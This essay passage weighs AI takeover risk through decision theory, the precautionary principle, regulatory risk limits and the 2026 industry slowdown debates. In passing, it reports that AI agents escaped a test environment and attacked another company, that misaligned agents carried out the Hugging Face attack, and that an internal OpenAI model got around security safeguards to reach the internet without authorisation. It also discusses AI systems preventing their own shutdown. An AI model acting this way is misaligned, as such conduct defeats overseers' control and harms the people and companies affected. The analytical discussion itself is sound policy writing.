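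If every trade improves her situation, and a series of improvements is itself an improvement, then the last ticket is better than the first. Accepting that conclusion is essentially fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. To avoid it, she has to deny either that every trade is an improvement or that a series of improvements is always an improvement overall.

If she says that some trade wasn't an improvement, at some point no increase in the reward, however large, makes up for a tiny fall in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. If she says that each trade was an improvement but the whole series wasn't, she gives up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. People who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A may pay for one trade after another and end up with what they started with.

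Beckstead and Thomas have an argument against timidity, seemingly the mildest of these options, that doesn't start from a certain outcome. Suppose a machine has a 10 percent chance of switching on, and saves 1,000 people if it does. An engineer offers a new version that saves 10,000 people, except that 1 percent of the time when it switches on, it saves only 999. That is surely better. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 in the 1 percent case, which is surely better again. After 1,000 such changes, the machine has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1,003 people, and saves nobody in the 1 percent case. Someone who prefers the original machine to a 9.9 percent chance of any reward, however large, must therefore deny either that every change was an improvement or that a series of improvements makes the last machine better than the first.

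### Ignoring, capping or accepting

One response is to treat small enough probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and Bradley Monton defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. This rule deals with the mugger, but someone has to choose the threshold. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, the Comte de Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000 in the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768, and Monton leaves the choice to each person, within reason.

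An arbitrary threshold may be tolerable, since speed limits are arbitrary too. A more serious problem is that the probability of an outcome depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Buffon's threshold was 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, which he thought such men ignore. But a risk of 1 in 10,000 a day adds up to 3.6 percent over a year. A constant risk of takeover that adds up to 10 percent by 2100 is only about 1 in 260,000 a day, so a person who applied Buffon's threshold to each day's risk would always ignore it. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that approaches of this kind can't escape the problem. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, one ticket is certain to win even though each ticket's chance is below Buffon's threshold.

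A refined version called tail discounting ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends, except to break ties, so it no longer matters how finely people divide the outcomes. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that if the chance of creating 10^80 good lives were just below the threshold, it would be no better than a chance just above the threshold of creating one. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen adds that someone who follows this rule can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of ignoring small probabilities leads either to fanatical choices of its own or to circular preferences.

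People could instead keep expected value and put a ceiling on how good anything can be. If the ceiling is B, a chance ε of any reward is worth at most ε × B, and the mugger can't raise it above that by promising more. But the value of an action then depends on how close the world already is to the ceiling. Wilkinson objects that people making a choice today might first have to find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived. With a ceiling, losing humanity's future might also hardly matter if enough creatures in distant galaxies were flourishing, which is hard to believe.

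A ceiling can also make people absurdly cautious. Beckstead and Thomas compare two coin flips. In the first, heads gives you 10^10 years of happy life and tails gives you an hour of misery. In the second, heads gives you 10^80 years of happy life and tails gives you an hour and one second of misery. If 10^10 years is close enough to the ceiling, you should choose the first flip to avoid the extra second of misery. They find a matching floor under bad outcomes even less plausible, because additional years of suffering don't seem less bad than earlier ones.

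Wilkinson concludes that we should accept fanaticism, and his case doesn't assume that expected value is correct. One of his arguments is that multiplying all the stakes by the same number shouldn't change which option is better. If saving one person for certain is better than a 90 percent chance of saving two, then saving 1,000 for certain should be better than a 90 percent chance of saving 2,000. Anyone who rejects fanaticism has to deny this or let imperceptible differences in probability have an enormous effect on their choices.

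He illustrates what accepting it means with a donor who can spend $2,000 either to save a child from malaria or to fund speculative research that has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. The fanatical choice is to fund the research and let the child die.

This is also the main objection to his view. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on very weak assumptions, people who accept fanaticism must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good. Barrett thinks that in practice they would have to spend their time looking for tiny differences in the probability of infinite value. Fanaticism is therefore a poor basis for worrying about AI takeover, because if a takeover would be a finite loss, a consistent fanatic would neglect it for any chance of an infinite reward.

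### Where AI takeover falls

The expected-value argument for reducing the risk of takeover doesn't depend on fanaticism if the risk is between 1 and 10 percent. Even Buffon's threshold, the higher of the two historical ones, is 100 times lower than 1 percent. The essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* similarly argues that wearing a seat belt isn't fanatical, because the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100. It adds that this doesn't justify large sacrifices for one-in-a-million chances.

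People who call the argument for preventing takeover a Pascal's mugging misdescribe it, at least when they are replying to someone who puts the chance of takeover at 5 percent, which is not a tiny probability. If they think that estimate is absurd, they disagree about the evidence, not about how to treat tiny probabilities. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* says that people sometimes misapply the term to any high-stakes case, whatever its probability.

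The lower estimates of sceptical forecasters also exceed the historical thresholds, but what a particular action can achieve may not.

| Probability | Compared with Buffon's 1 in 10,000 | Compared with Condorcet's 1 in 144,768 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 times as high | About 14,500 times as high |
| 1% | 100 times as high | About 1,450 times as high |
| 0.4%, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 | 40 times as high | About 580 times as high |
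| 0.12%, the sceptics' final median in the adversarial collaboration | 12 times as high | About 170 times as high |
| 1 in 100,000, a reduction in risk from $1 billion of spending | A tenth as high | 1.4 times as high |
| 1 in a billion, the share of that reduction from a $100,000 grant | 100,000 times lower | About 6,900 times lower |

Suppose a safety programme would remove a hundredth of the risk. If the risk is 10 percent, the programme has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If the risk is 0.12 percent, the chance is about 1 in 83,000, which Buffon would ignore but Condorcet wouldn't. So the objection has more force against people who accept a sceptic's estimate and still want to spend heavily.

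The objection is strongest when a single donor or researcher is deciding what to do. On the assumption used in the summary of Kosonen's paper, $1 billion spent on AI safety would lower the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. If every dollar does equal good, a $100,000 grant lowers it by one in a billion. With 8 billion people alive, that saves eight lives on average. At Wilkinson's price of $2,000 a life, the same money spent on malaria nets would almost certainly save about 50.

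If the donor counts only people alive now, she should buy the nets. If she counts nine future lives for every present one, the grant saves 80 lives on average and looks better, though it is almost certain to achieve nothing. If she counts a trillion future lives for every present one, she would prefer the grant even if it were a billion times less likely to work. Her choice then depends almost entirely on the size of the future, and the comparison with the mugger is fair.

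The grant saves more lives on average than the nets under more optimistic assumptions, even if only people alive today are counted. If the risk is 10 percent and $1 billion would remove a hundredth of it, the grant lowers the risk by 1 in 10 million and saves 800 living people on average. But the grant still has a 99.99999 percent chance of making no difference, so a donor who followed Buffon or Condorcet would buy the nets anyway.

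Kosonen calls this the No Difference Argument and rejects it. One problem is that 10,000 donors could each round their own effect down to zero and together fail to fund a programme with a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Voters also have a very small chance of making a difference, yet few people call voting fanatical. If a voter has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would make 300 million people $100 better off each, her vote is worth $3,000 to the country on average.

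The comparison with voting is good but incomplete. A voter knows that officials will count her vote and that enough votes will elect her candidate, but a donor to AI safety doesn't know whether the programme works at all. If it doesn't, 10,000 grants achieve no more than one. The figure of 1 in 10 million comes from dividing a guess about the programme by 10,000, not from evidence about the donor's own grant, which might do much more good than average or might do harm.

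Even with these doubts, her chance of making a difference is far larger than in philosophers' most extreme cases. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, discusses an action that changes the probability of a vast future by 10^−30. On the cautious figures above, even a $100 donation changes the probability of human extinction by about 10^−12, which is a billion billion times as much.

### "Low probability, high impact"

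People who plan for disasters often call events such as AI takeover "low probability, high impact". The phrase is a reasonable description of an asteroid strike, but the objection to using it for takeover is that it makes a risk of 10 percent or more sound remote. A surgeon would mislead a patient by describing a one in ten chance of dying in an operation as a low probability. Like "moderate risk" in an opinion poll, the phrase could stand for very different numbers, and listeners may assume a tiny one because it sounds like a description of a freak accident.

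It can also mislead in the other direction, by giving a speculative scenario priority because of its stakes alone. Once an advocate has conceded that the probability is low, showing that it is ten times lower still seems to change nothing, because the advocate can reply that the impact is still high. Anyone who can describe a terrible enough outcome can then demand attention and money for preventing it, and people will spend little time asking whether the outcome is realistic.

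Yudkowsky has some sympathy with this second complaint, though he thinks takeover is likely. He has said that people who work on existential risk shouldn't argue from tiny probabilities of huge impacts, because an argument that works for any probability makes its user insensitive to the facts. He also thinks that some ways of reducing existential risk have at least a moderate chance of success, and that these should come first.

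A good test is to ask a policy's advocates how low the probability of catastrophe would have to be before they dropped the policy. Someone who would drop it at 0.1 percent is relying on an estimate that others can challenge, while someone who would keep it at one in a trillion is relying on the stakes. Both might describe the probability as "very small", so it is better to give the number, the event and the date.

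### Vivid outcomes and uneventful experience

In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when an outcome is vivid and provokes strong emotions, people focus on how bad it is and give little attention to how likely it is. He draws on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. The median participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a painful electric shock and $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. When the threat was losing $20, the amounts were $1 and $18, which are much closer to what the probabilities justify.

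If people react to the risk of takeover as they did to the risk of the electric shock, someone who pictures their children dying may be about as afraid at a probability of 1 percent as at 20 percent. Their fear would then be weak evidence of what they think the probability is. But probability neglect doesn't show that the fear is excessive, since they could be overreacting to the 1 percent or underreacting to the 20 percent.

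People also neglect probabilities by ignoring a danger altogether. Wilkinson cites a study in which many respondents considered an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another experiment, subjects wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. Wilkinson uses these results to argue that we shouldn't trust our intuitions against fanaticism. The results are at least a good reason to distrust the feeling that a 1 percent chance is practically zero.

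People may give a rare event too much or too little weight depending on how they learned about it. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004) offered people a choice between losing 3 for certain and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The average losses are almost equal, at 3 and 3.2. Of those who read a description of the odds, 64 percent chose the certain loss. Of those who learned the odds by trying both options on a computer as often as they liked, 28 percent did. People overweighted the rare loss when they had read about it and underweighted it when they knew it from experience.

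Much of the difference probably came from small samples, since people typically tried the options about 15 times in all. Someone who tries the risky option seven times has a 48 percent chance of never seeing the large loss.

Nobody has experienced an AI takeover. A programmer who has used AI systems every day for years has a large sample with no takeover in it, while someone who has just read a detailed scenario has only the description. If Hertwig's finding applies here, the programmer will tend to give takeover too little weight and the reader too much. It may well not apply, because the participants chose between small sums with fixed odds, and even the programmer's large sample may contain no systems capable of taking over.

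People can check themselves for either bias. Someone who feels that a 5 percent chance of catastrophe is too small to bother with could ask whether they would leave their house uninsured if it had a 5 percent chance of burning down. Someone who is terrified could ask whether they would feel any better if the chance of catastrophe were 0.05 percent.

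## Precaution against ruin, and limits on tolerable risk

A homeowner with fire insurance can use the money to rebuild, but humanity couldn't recover from extinction, and probably couldn't recover from permanently losing control to AI systems. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) call losses of this kind ruin and argue that people shouldn't weigh them against possible benefits at all. In their view, nobody should take an action suspected of risking ruin without near-certainty that it is safe, and whoever proposes the action has to provide the evidence.

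### A rule for ruin only

Most versions of the precautionary principle cover more dangers than the version from Taleb and colleagues, and demand less. The Rio Declaration of 1992 applies to any threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, but it only says that governments shouldn't use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Taleb and colleagues limit their principle to harm that is irreversible and systemic, meaning that it spreads through a whole system. For other harms, they recommend ordinary risk management.

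Taleb and colleagues accept cost-benefit analysis for small-scale nuclear power because engineers have studied the danger for decades and a meltdown in one country, though it can poison a region, doesn't cause meltdowns elsewhere. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can cross with wild plants and enter nearly everyone's diet. They don't apply the precautionary principle to vaccines, or to crossing the road, since a pedestrian's death doesn't endanger the rest of humanity.

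### Why small risks of ruin add up

Taleb and colleagues' main argument is that the risk of ruin accumulates over repeated exposures, as yearly risks do. If each exposure carries a chance p of ruin, the chance of ruin within n exposures is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 percent, the chance of ruin is about 10 percent after ten exposures, 63 percent after 100 and 99 percent after 500. A smaller p only delays this. For any small p, the chance is about 63 percent after 1/p exposures, so a risk of 1 in 10,000 reaches that level after 10,000 exposures. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable, because whatever makes one exposure seem reasonable will make the next seem reasonable too.

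An average over many players hides the risk of ruin. Suppose a gamble has a 1 percent chance of wiping out everything a player owns and otherwise makes them 10 percent richer. If 100 people try it once, about one of them goes broke and the group ends up 8.9 percent richer on average. If each of them stakes everything 100 times in a row, about 63 go broke. The survivors each have nearly 14,000 times what they started with, which raises the group's expected average to about 5,000 times the starting amount. After 1,000 rounds the expected average is higher still, but only about one player in 23,000 would have any money left.

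In *Skin in the Game* (2018), Taleb points out that if the 28th of 100 gamblers goes broke, the 29th can still play, but a single gambler who goes broke on day 28 can't play on day 29. Humanity is like the single gambler because it has only one history and can't pool its results with others.

The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same and that the exposures never stop. If the first exposure carries a 1 percent chance of ruin and each later one carries half as much as the one before, the total never reaches 2 percent. Whether the calculation applies to AI therefore depends heavily on how the risk changes as development continues. If every new generation of the most capable models carried a 1 percent chance of takeover, 100 generations would make a takeover more likely than not. But developers might learn from each generation and so reduce the risk, or the danger might come in a single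 transition, after which people have either lost control or found a reliable way to keep it. A one-time 5 percent chance of takeover would still be serious, but it would not accumulate over repeated exposures.

Taleb and colleagues have another argument that covers one-off risks. They count the harm from ruin as infinite because it lasts forever, so any probability of ruin above zero gives an infinite expected loss. This argument has the same problem as Weitzman's infinite losses, because it would justify giving up almost anything to avoid an absurdly small risk. It also can't rank two options that both carry some risk of ruin. A 1 percent chance and a 50 percent chance of an infinite loss have the same expected loss, but nobody would be indifferent between them.

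They partly avoid this by treating some risks as practically zero. The Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years, so we needn't worry that scratching our noses will end life on it. That argument works for nose-scratching, but it doesn't help with a technology that has no such record, or with a choice between building a dangerous system and letting somebody else build it.

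### Whether AI meets the conditions

An AI takeover would be systemic and, more or less by definition, irreversible, since it means lasting control. Taleb and colleagues illustrate the danger of uniformity with the Irish potato famine, in which one disease destroyed so much of the crop because the plants were nearly identical. Millions of copies of one AI model have a similar weakness. Taleb and colleagues also trust things that have developed through long trial and error, because most mistakes die out locally, but frontier AI has not developed that way.

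"AI" is too broad a category for this test, though. The principle doesn't cover narrow models whose failures stay local, and is much more relevant to general systems that can act across the internet, copy themselves or do AI research.

The harder condition is that there must be a suspected risk. Taleb and colleagues say that analysts can work out whether a harm would spread without knowing exactly what would go wrong. Modified crops, for example, can spread through pollen. AI agents have already escaped from a test environment and attacked another company, but people stopped them, and nobody has yet seen a system that people couldn't stop. When Taleb told Walker that people can shut down a computer, he was in effect denying that the harm would be irreversible. People who disagree about takeover will therefore disagree about the principle too, because those who agree with Taleb should conclude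 that it doesn't apply, while those who think a sufficiently capable system could prevent its own shutdown should conclude that it does.

For those who think it applies, the demand for near-certainty is extremely strict. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, testers need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble situations in which the system could really take over, which nobody can safely arrange. A long period without disaster is also weak evidence of safety. Farmers have grown modified crops commercially for about 30 years without a global disaster, but if the yearly risk were 1 in 1,000, the chance of 30 years without one would still be 97 percent. Taleb and colleagues compare relying on such a record to calling Russian roulette safe because the last shot was harmless.

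In practice, their rule would probably ban the most capable systems for decades. Some readers will conclude that the rule is unreasonable, and others that nobody should build the systems.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has endorsed a milder version. In September 2026 he told the United Nations Security Council that developers shouldn't train AI systems unless they can make a strong case that people will stay in control (The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*). This rule also puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. But a "strong case" is a much lower standard than near-certainty, and the rule's effect depends heavily on who decides whether the case is strong enough.

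### When precaution forbids every option

Cass Sunstein makes the best-known objection to strong precaution. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that every option carries risks, so a principle that forbids risky actions forbids everything, including the precaution. A government that blocks a new medicine because of possible side effects leaves patients exposed to the disease. One that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. In his view, people think the principle can guide decisions only because they notice some of the dangers and overlook the rest.

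Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein doesn't distinguish local harm from global ruin. That distinction answers most of his examples, since humanity won't die out for lack of one medicine. They also reject the claim that the world needs genetically modified crops to prevent famine, comparing it to urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty. They argue that better farm policies could reduce hunger without adding a new risk.

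The reply is weaker when abstaining could also lead to ruin. A long delay in developing AI would leave people exposed to engineered pandemics and nuclear war without whatever help AI might offer. And if only careful developers stop, someone less careful may build the same systems.

Suppose careful developers have a 5 percent chance of causing a takeover if they continue. If they stop, a reckless rival has a 60 percent chance of building the system instead, and a 15 percent chance of causing a takeover if it does. Stopping then leaves a risk of 0.6 × 0.15, or 9 percent, which is higher than the 5 percent risk of continuing. If an agreement with the rival cut its chance of building the system to 20 percent, stopping would lower the risk to 3 percent. Stopping can therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on what others do.

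In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007), Sunstein defends several versions of precaution against catastrophes. The mildest only requires regulators to take the expected value of unlikely disasters seriously, because people tend to neglect dangers they have never experienced. A stronger version adds a margin of safety, much as people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. If nobody can assign probabilities, he thinks it can be sensible to avoid the option with the worst possible outcome, as long as that outcome is much worse than the alternatives and avoiding it isn't extraordinarily expensive. In every version, regulators must also count the risks that their precautions create.

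### Choosing by the worst case

Decision theorists call this last rule maximin. Someone following it chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule it would be ridiculous. The worst outcome of going out to dinner is death by food poisoning or traffic, so people would stay at home.

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate change, asks when maximin is reasonable. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he takes three conditions from John Rawls and adds a fourth:

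1. People have no reliable information about the probabilities.
2. They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that they could not accept.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to use, one condition for choosing by the worst case is met. That would lend some support to the restrictions on AI development that they oppose. Someone who has good reasons for a 5 percent estimate should weigh that probability instead of choosing by the worst case.

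AI fits the condition about gains least well. Jones's model suggests that people who already live comfortably would gain little from even enormous wealth but would value longer lives very highly. A healthy 25-year-old might be content to wait for AI's benefits, but someone with an incurable cancer has a great deal to gain beyond the minimum that caution guarantees, because that minimum is an early death.

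Most people would find a takeover unacceptable, but Gardiner's argument also requires the cautious option to have an acceptable worst case. If stopping AI could lead to a permanent dictatorship or an unstoppable pandemic, the worst case of both options is ruin, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. People would have to go back to estimating how likely each ruin is.

The requirement that outcomes be realistic rules out threats like the one in Pascal's mugging. It won't satisfy anyone who thinks an AI takeover is science fiction, but it is easier to agree on than a probability, since two people can both consider a takeover realistic without deciding whether its chance is 1 percent or 10 percent.

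### What regulators tolerate elsewhere

Regulators of dangerous industries set a level of risk that companies normally may not exceed, then press them to go lower, rather than asking for near-certainty.

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year as intolerable for workers, except in unusual circumstances. For members of the public, who haven't chosen the risk, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. The HSE considers risks below 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable. Between these levels, companies must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which in British law means paying for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

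Large accidents have separate limits. The HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency at a major industrial site is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety Assessment Principles* (2014) set a basic safety level of 1 in 100,000 a year for nuclear accidents that kill 100 or more.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided in 1986 that reactor accidents should add no more than a thousandth to the risk of accidental death that people nearby already face. It also uses a benchmark of less than one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Power reactors worldwide have run for a total of about 20,000 years, and at least five cores have melted, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 years, which is worse than the American benchmark,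 although not all of these reactors had to meet it. Regulators learned from each accident, but nobody would be able to do that after an AI takeover.

A 10 percent chance of a takeover by 2100 is equivalent to about 1.4 in 1,000 a year, if the yearly risk is constant. The table compares this with the limits above. It also includes the sceptics' final median forecast for existential catastrophe from AI in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, which was 0.12 percent, or about 1 in 62,000 a year.

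| Limit | Yearly level | 10% by 2100 | 0.12% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1.4 times the limit | A sixtieth of it |
| HSE, death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 14 times | A sixth |
| HSE, broadly acceptable | 1 in a million | 1,400 times | 16 times |
| HSE, 50 or more deaths at one site | 1 in 5,000 | 7 times | A twelfth |
| Office for Nuclear Regulation, 100 or more deaths | 1 in 100,000 | 140 times | 1.6 times |

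An estimate of the risk by 2100 has to be below about 0.7 percent to meet the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12 percent is well below that, but it would still slightly exceed the limit for a nuclear accident that kills 100 people.

These comparisons are rough. The limits for individuals apply to the risk of death, and a takeover might leave many people alive. If it killed half of humanity, each person's risk would be seven times the public limit instead of 14 times. The constant yearly rate is also a simplification. Engineers estimate reactor risks from the failure records of pumps, valves and pipes, whereas the 10 percent is a subjective estimate, and another well-informed person might say 0.1 percent. The limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to a single source of danger with particular benefits, so a society might reasonably tolerate more risk from a technology that could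 cure most diseases.

Other differences make takeover look worse. The limits were written for accidents that a country survives, not for billions of deaths. Regulators also tolerate a 100-death accident less often than a single death. If the tolerable frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the HSE's 1 in 5,000 for 50 deaths would become 1 in 400 billion for four billion deaths. That number shouldn't be taken seriously as a target, because no one could show that a technology meets it. But it is hard to see why the limit for losing half of humanity should be looser than the limit for losing 100 people.

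A well-known case of a limit for ruin itself comes from the American atomic bomb project, where some physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, Arthur Compton decided not to proceed if the chance was more than about three in a million. The physicist Hans Bethe later denied that there was ever such a probability, since the calculations showed that ignition was impossible. AI developers have no comparable equations for assessing the risk of takeover.

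### Numbers in AI rules and company frameworks

AI companies mostly don't set limits of this kind. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be, from capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company must add safeguards or stop. They found that companies had used a system's capabilities to define when it is too risky to release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise describes capability thresholds as the most common approach.

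AI companies have a good reason to base limits on a model's abilities rather than on the probability of disaster. They can test whether a model can find software flaws or help with a pathogen, but they can't test for a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. Someone still has to decide which abilities are too dangerous, though, and that decision is hard to justify without a risk threshold.

Koessler and colleagues suggest using risk thresholds mainly to choose capability thresholds. Suppose a company accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that its model helps someone cause a disaster of a certain size. If it expects a serious attempt in one year out of 100, an attempt with the model's help may have at most a 1 percent chance of success. Testers can look for the abilities that would raise the chance above 1 percent. To apply this method to takeover, the company would need to estimate how often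 a system would try to seize control and how often it would succeed, and it has no past attempts to count.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores OpenAI's framework zero on whether it states its risk tolerance fully in numbers. The framework defines a "Critical" capability as one that presents "a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat vector". Its examples include a capability that could cause millions of deaths and AI that improves itself so fast that human control is in doubt. The framework gives no probability for either, so "meaningful" could mean 1 in 20 or 1 in 20,000.

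Governments haven't set a maximum acceptable probability of an AI catastrophe. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) asks companies that sign it to define levels of risk in advance, including for loss of control, and to say which levels they accept. Companies may describe these levels mainly by capability, and the code sets no maximum probability. California's SB 53 (2025) defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but it doesn't limit how likely such an incident may be.

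On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a new kind of numerical limit. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. To go beyond the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor its models. Such a threshold is more precise than "meaningful risk", and outsiders could check it. But it is another capability threshold, and choosing the number would still require judging how dangerous a model at that level is.

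Companies also publish risk reports assessing their own models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds those from Anthropic and OpenAI valuable because they often reveal embarrassing or alarming things. He wants independent audits, but doubts that a law could specify risk reports well enough to prevent an unwilling company from gaming them. He also says that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a different one for its actual policy.

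### The decisions of 2026

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to build the means to control the pace of AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). In September, Dario Amodei went further and called for a slowdown.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing frontier AI development. First, AI has been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Second, the Hugging Face attack convinced him that agents as misaligned as those involved, but more capable, could cause catastrophic damage. He thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he now believes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach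 critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments' help where the law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei doesn't want to halt training, and he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restricting exports of advanced chips for that reason.

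In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". He is surely right that the probability depends on what people do, which is also why Christiano gave different figures for different levels of effort. But a decision still requires some idea of how small the risk would be after the right choices, because "very small" could describe both one in 100 and one in a million, and only the second would satisfy a nuclear regulator.

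Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. He fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from AI, and believes developers can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that the point about authoritarian states counts only against a pause that excludes them, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that included everyone. He also complains that Amodei barely argues for his claim that AI can be safe.

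Both leading companies have slowed down somewhat. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The company said the pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards.

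Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, who says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He says no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial, because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

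A six-week delay may be substantial for a company, but it is short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for. If safety work removed a tenth of the risk each year, as in one of Bostrom's examples, a six-week delay across the whole industry would lower a 10 percent risk to about 9.9 percent. A delay at one company would probably do less, since other companies could carry on.

Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to improve later ones. If a new generation takes 20 weeks, the wait adds only 10%. If AI research sped up until a generation took one week, the wait would triple the time to three weeks. The rule would therefore slow development only slightly now and much more during an intelligence explosion, provided that Anthropic kept to it when it was losing the most by waiting.

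Altman and Brockman's statement of 30 November comes closer to a rule against ruin. OpenAI said it would give up superintelligence altogether rather than let people lose control of the future to it, and that every frontier company should make the same commitment, NDTV Profit reports. Taleb and colleagues would presumably approve of the sentiment, but they would want proof before training, and the companies still intend to judge much of the evidence themselves.

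The US administration has refused to slow AI development. On 13 September, President Trump told reporters that the United States leads China in AI, that he wants to keep that lead, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He said guardrails were possible but that "negative forces" were raising things that won't happen, according to Stanciuc. The next day he claimed that the only guardrail the country needs is a smart president (CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026)). At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he called the technology "almost completely good", said its bad elements need careful management, and opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*).

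His reasons amount to a low estimate of the risk and a worst case of his own, in which China wins. The second reason is serious, because a slowdown could raise the risk of takeover if it gave the lead to a less careful developer. But it supports slowing down together with China, or protecting the American lead by other means, at least as much as it supports not slowing down. It also assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it, which the people asking for a slowdown doubt.

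Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, expects no significant safety legislation or global cooperation before a major incident. Waiting for an accident is a tolerable way to learn about most technologies, but Taleb and colleagues object that when the risk is ruin, the evidence arrives too late. Waiting could still work for AI if smaller disasters come first and people act on them, as many sceptics expect.

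The administration has accepted some controls. On 3 December, officials met the six companies that signed the White House's AI accord in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. A committee of each company's board is also due to meet by that date to review compliance. The announced milestones don't set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.
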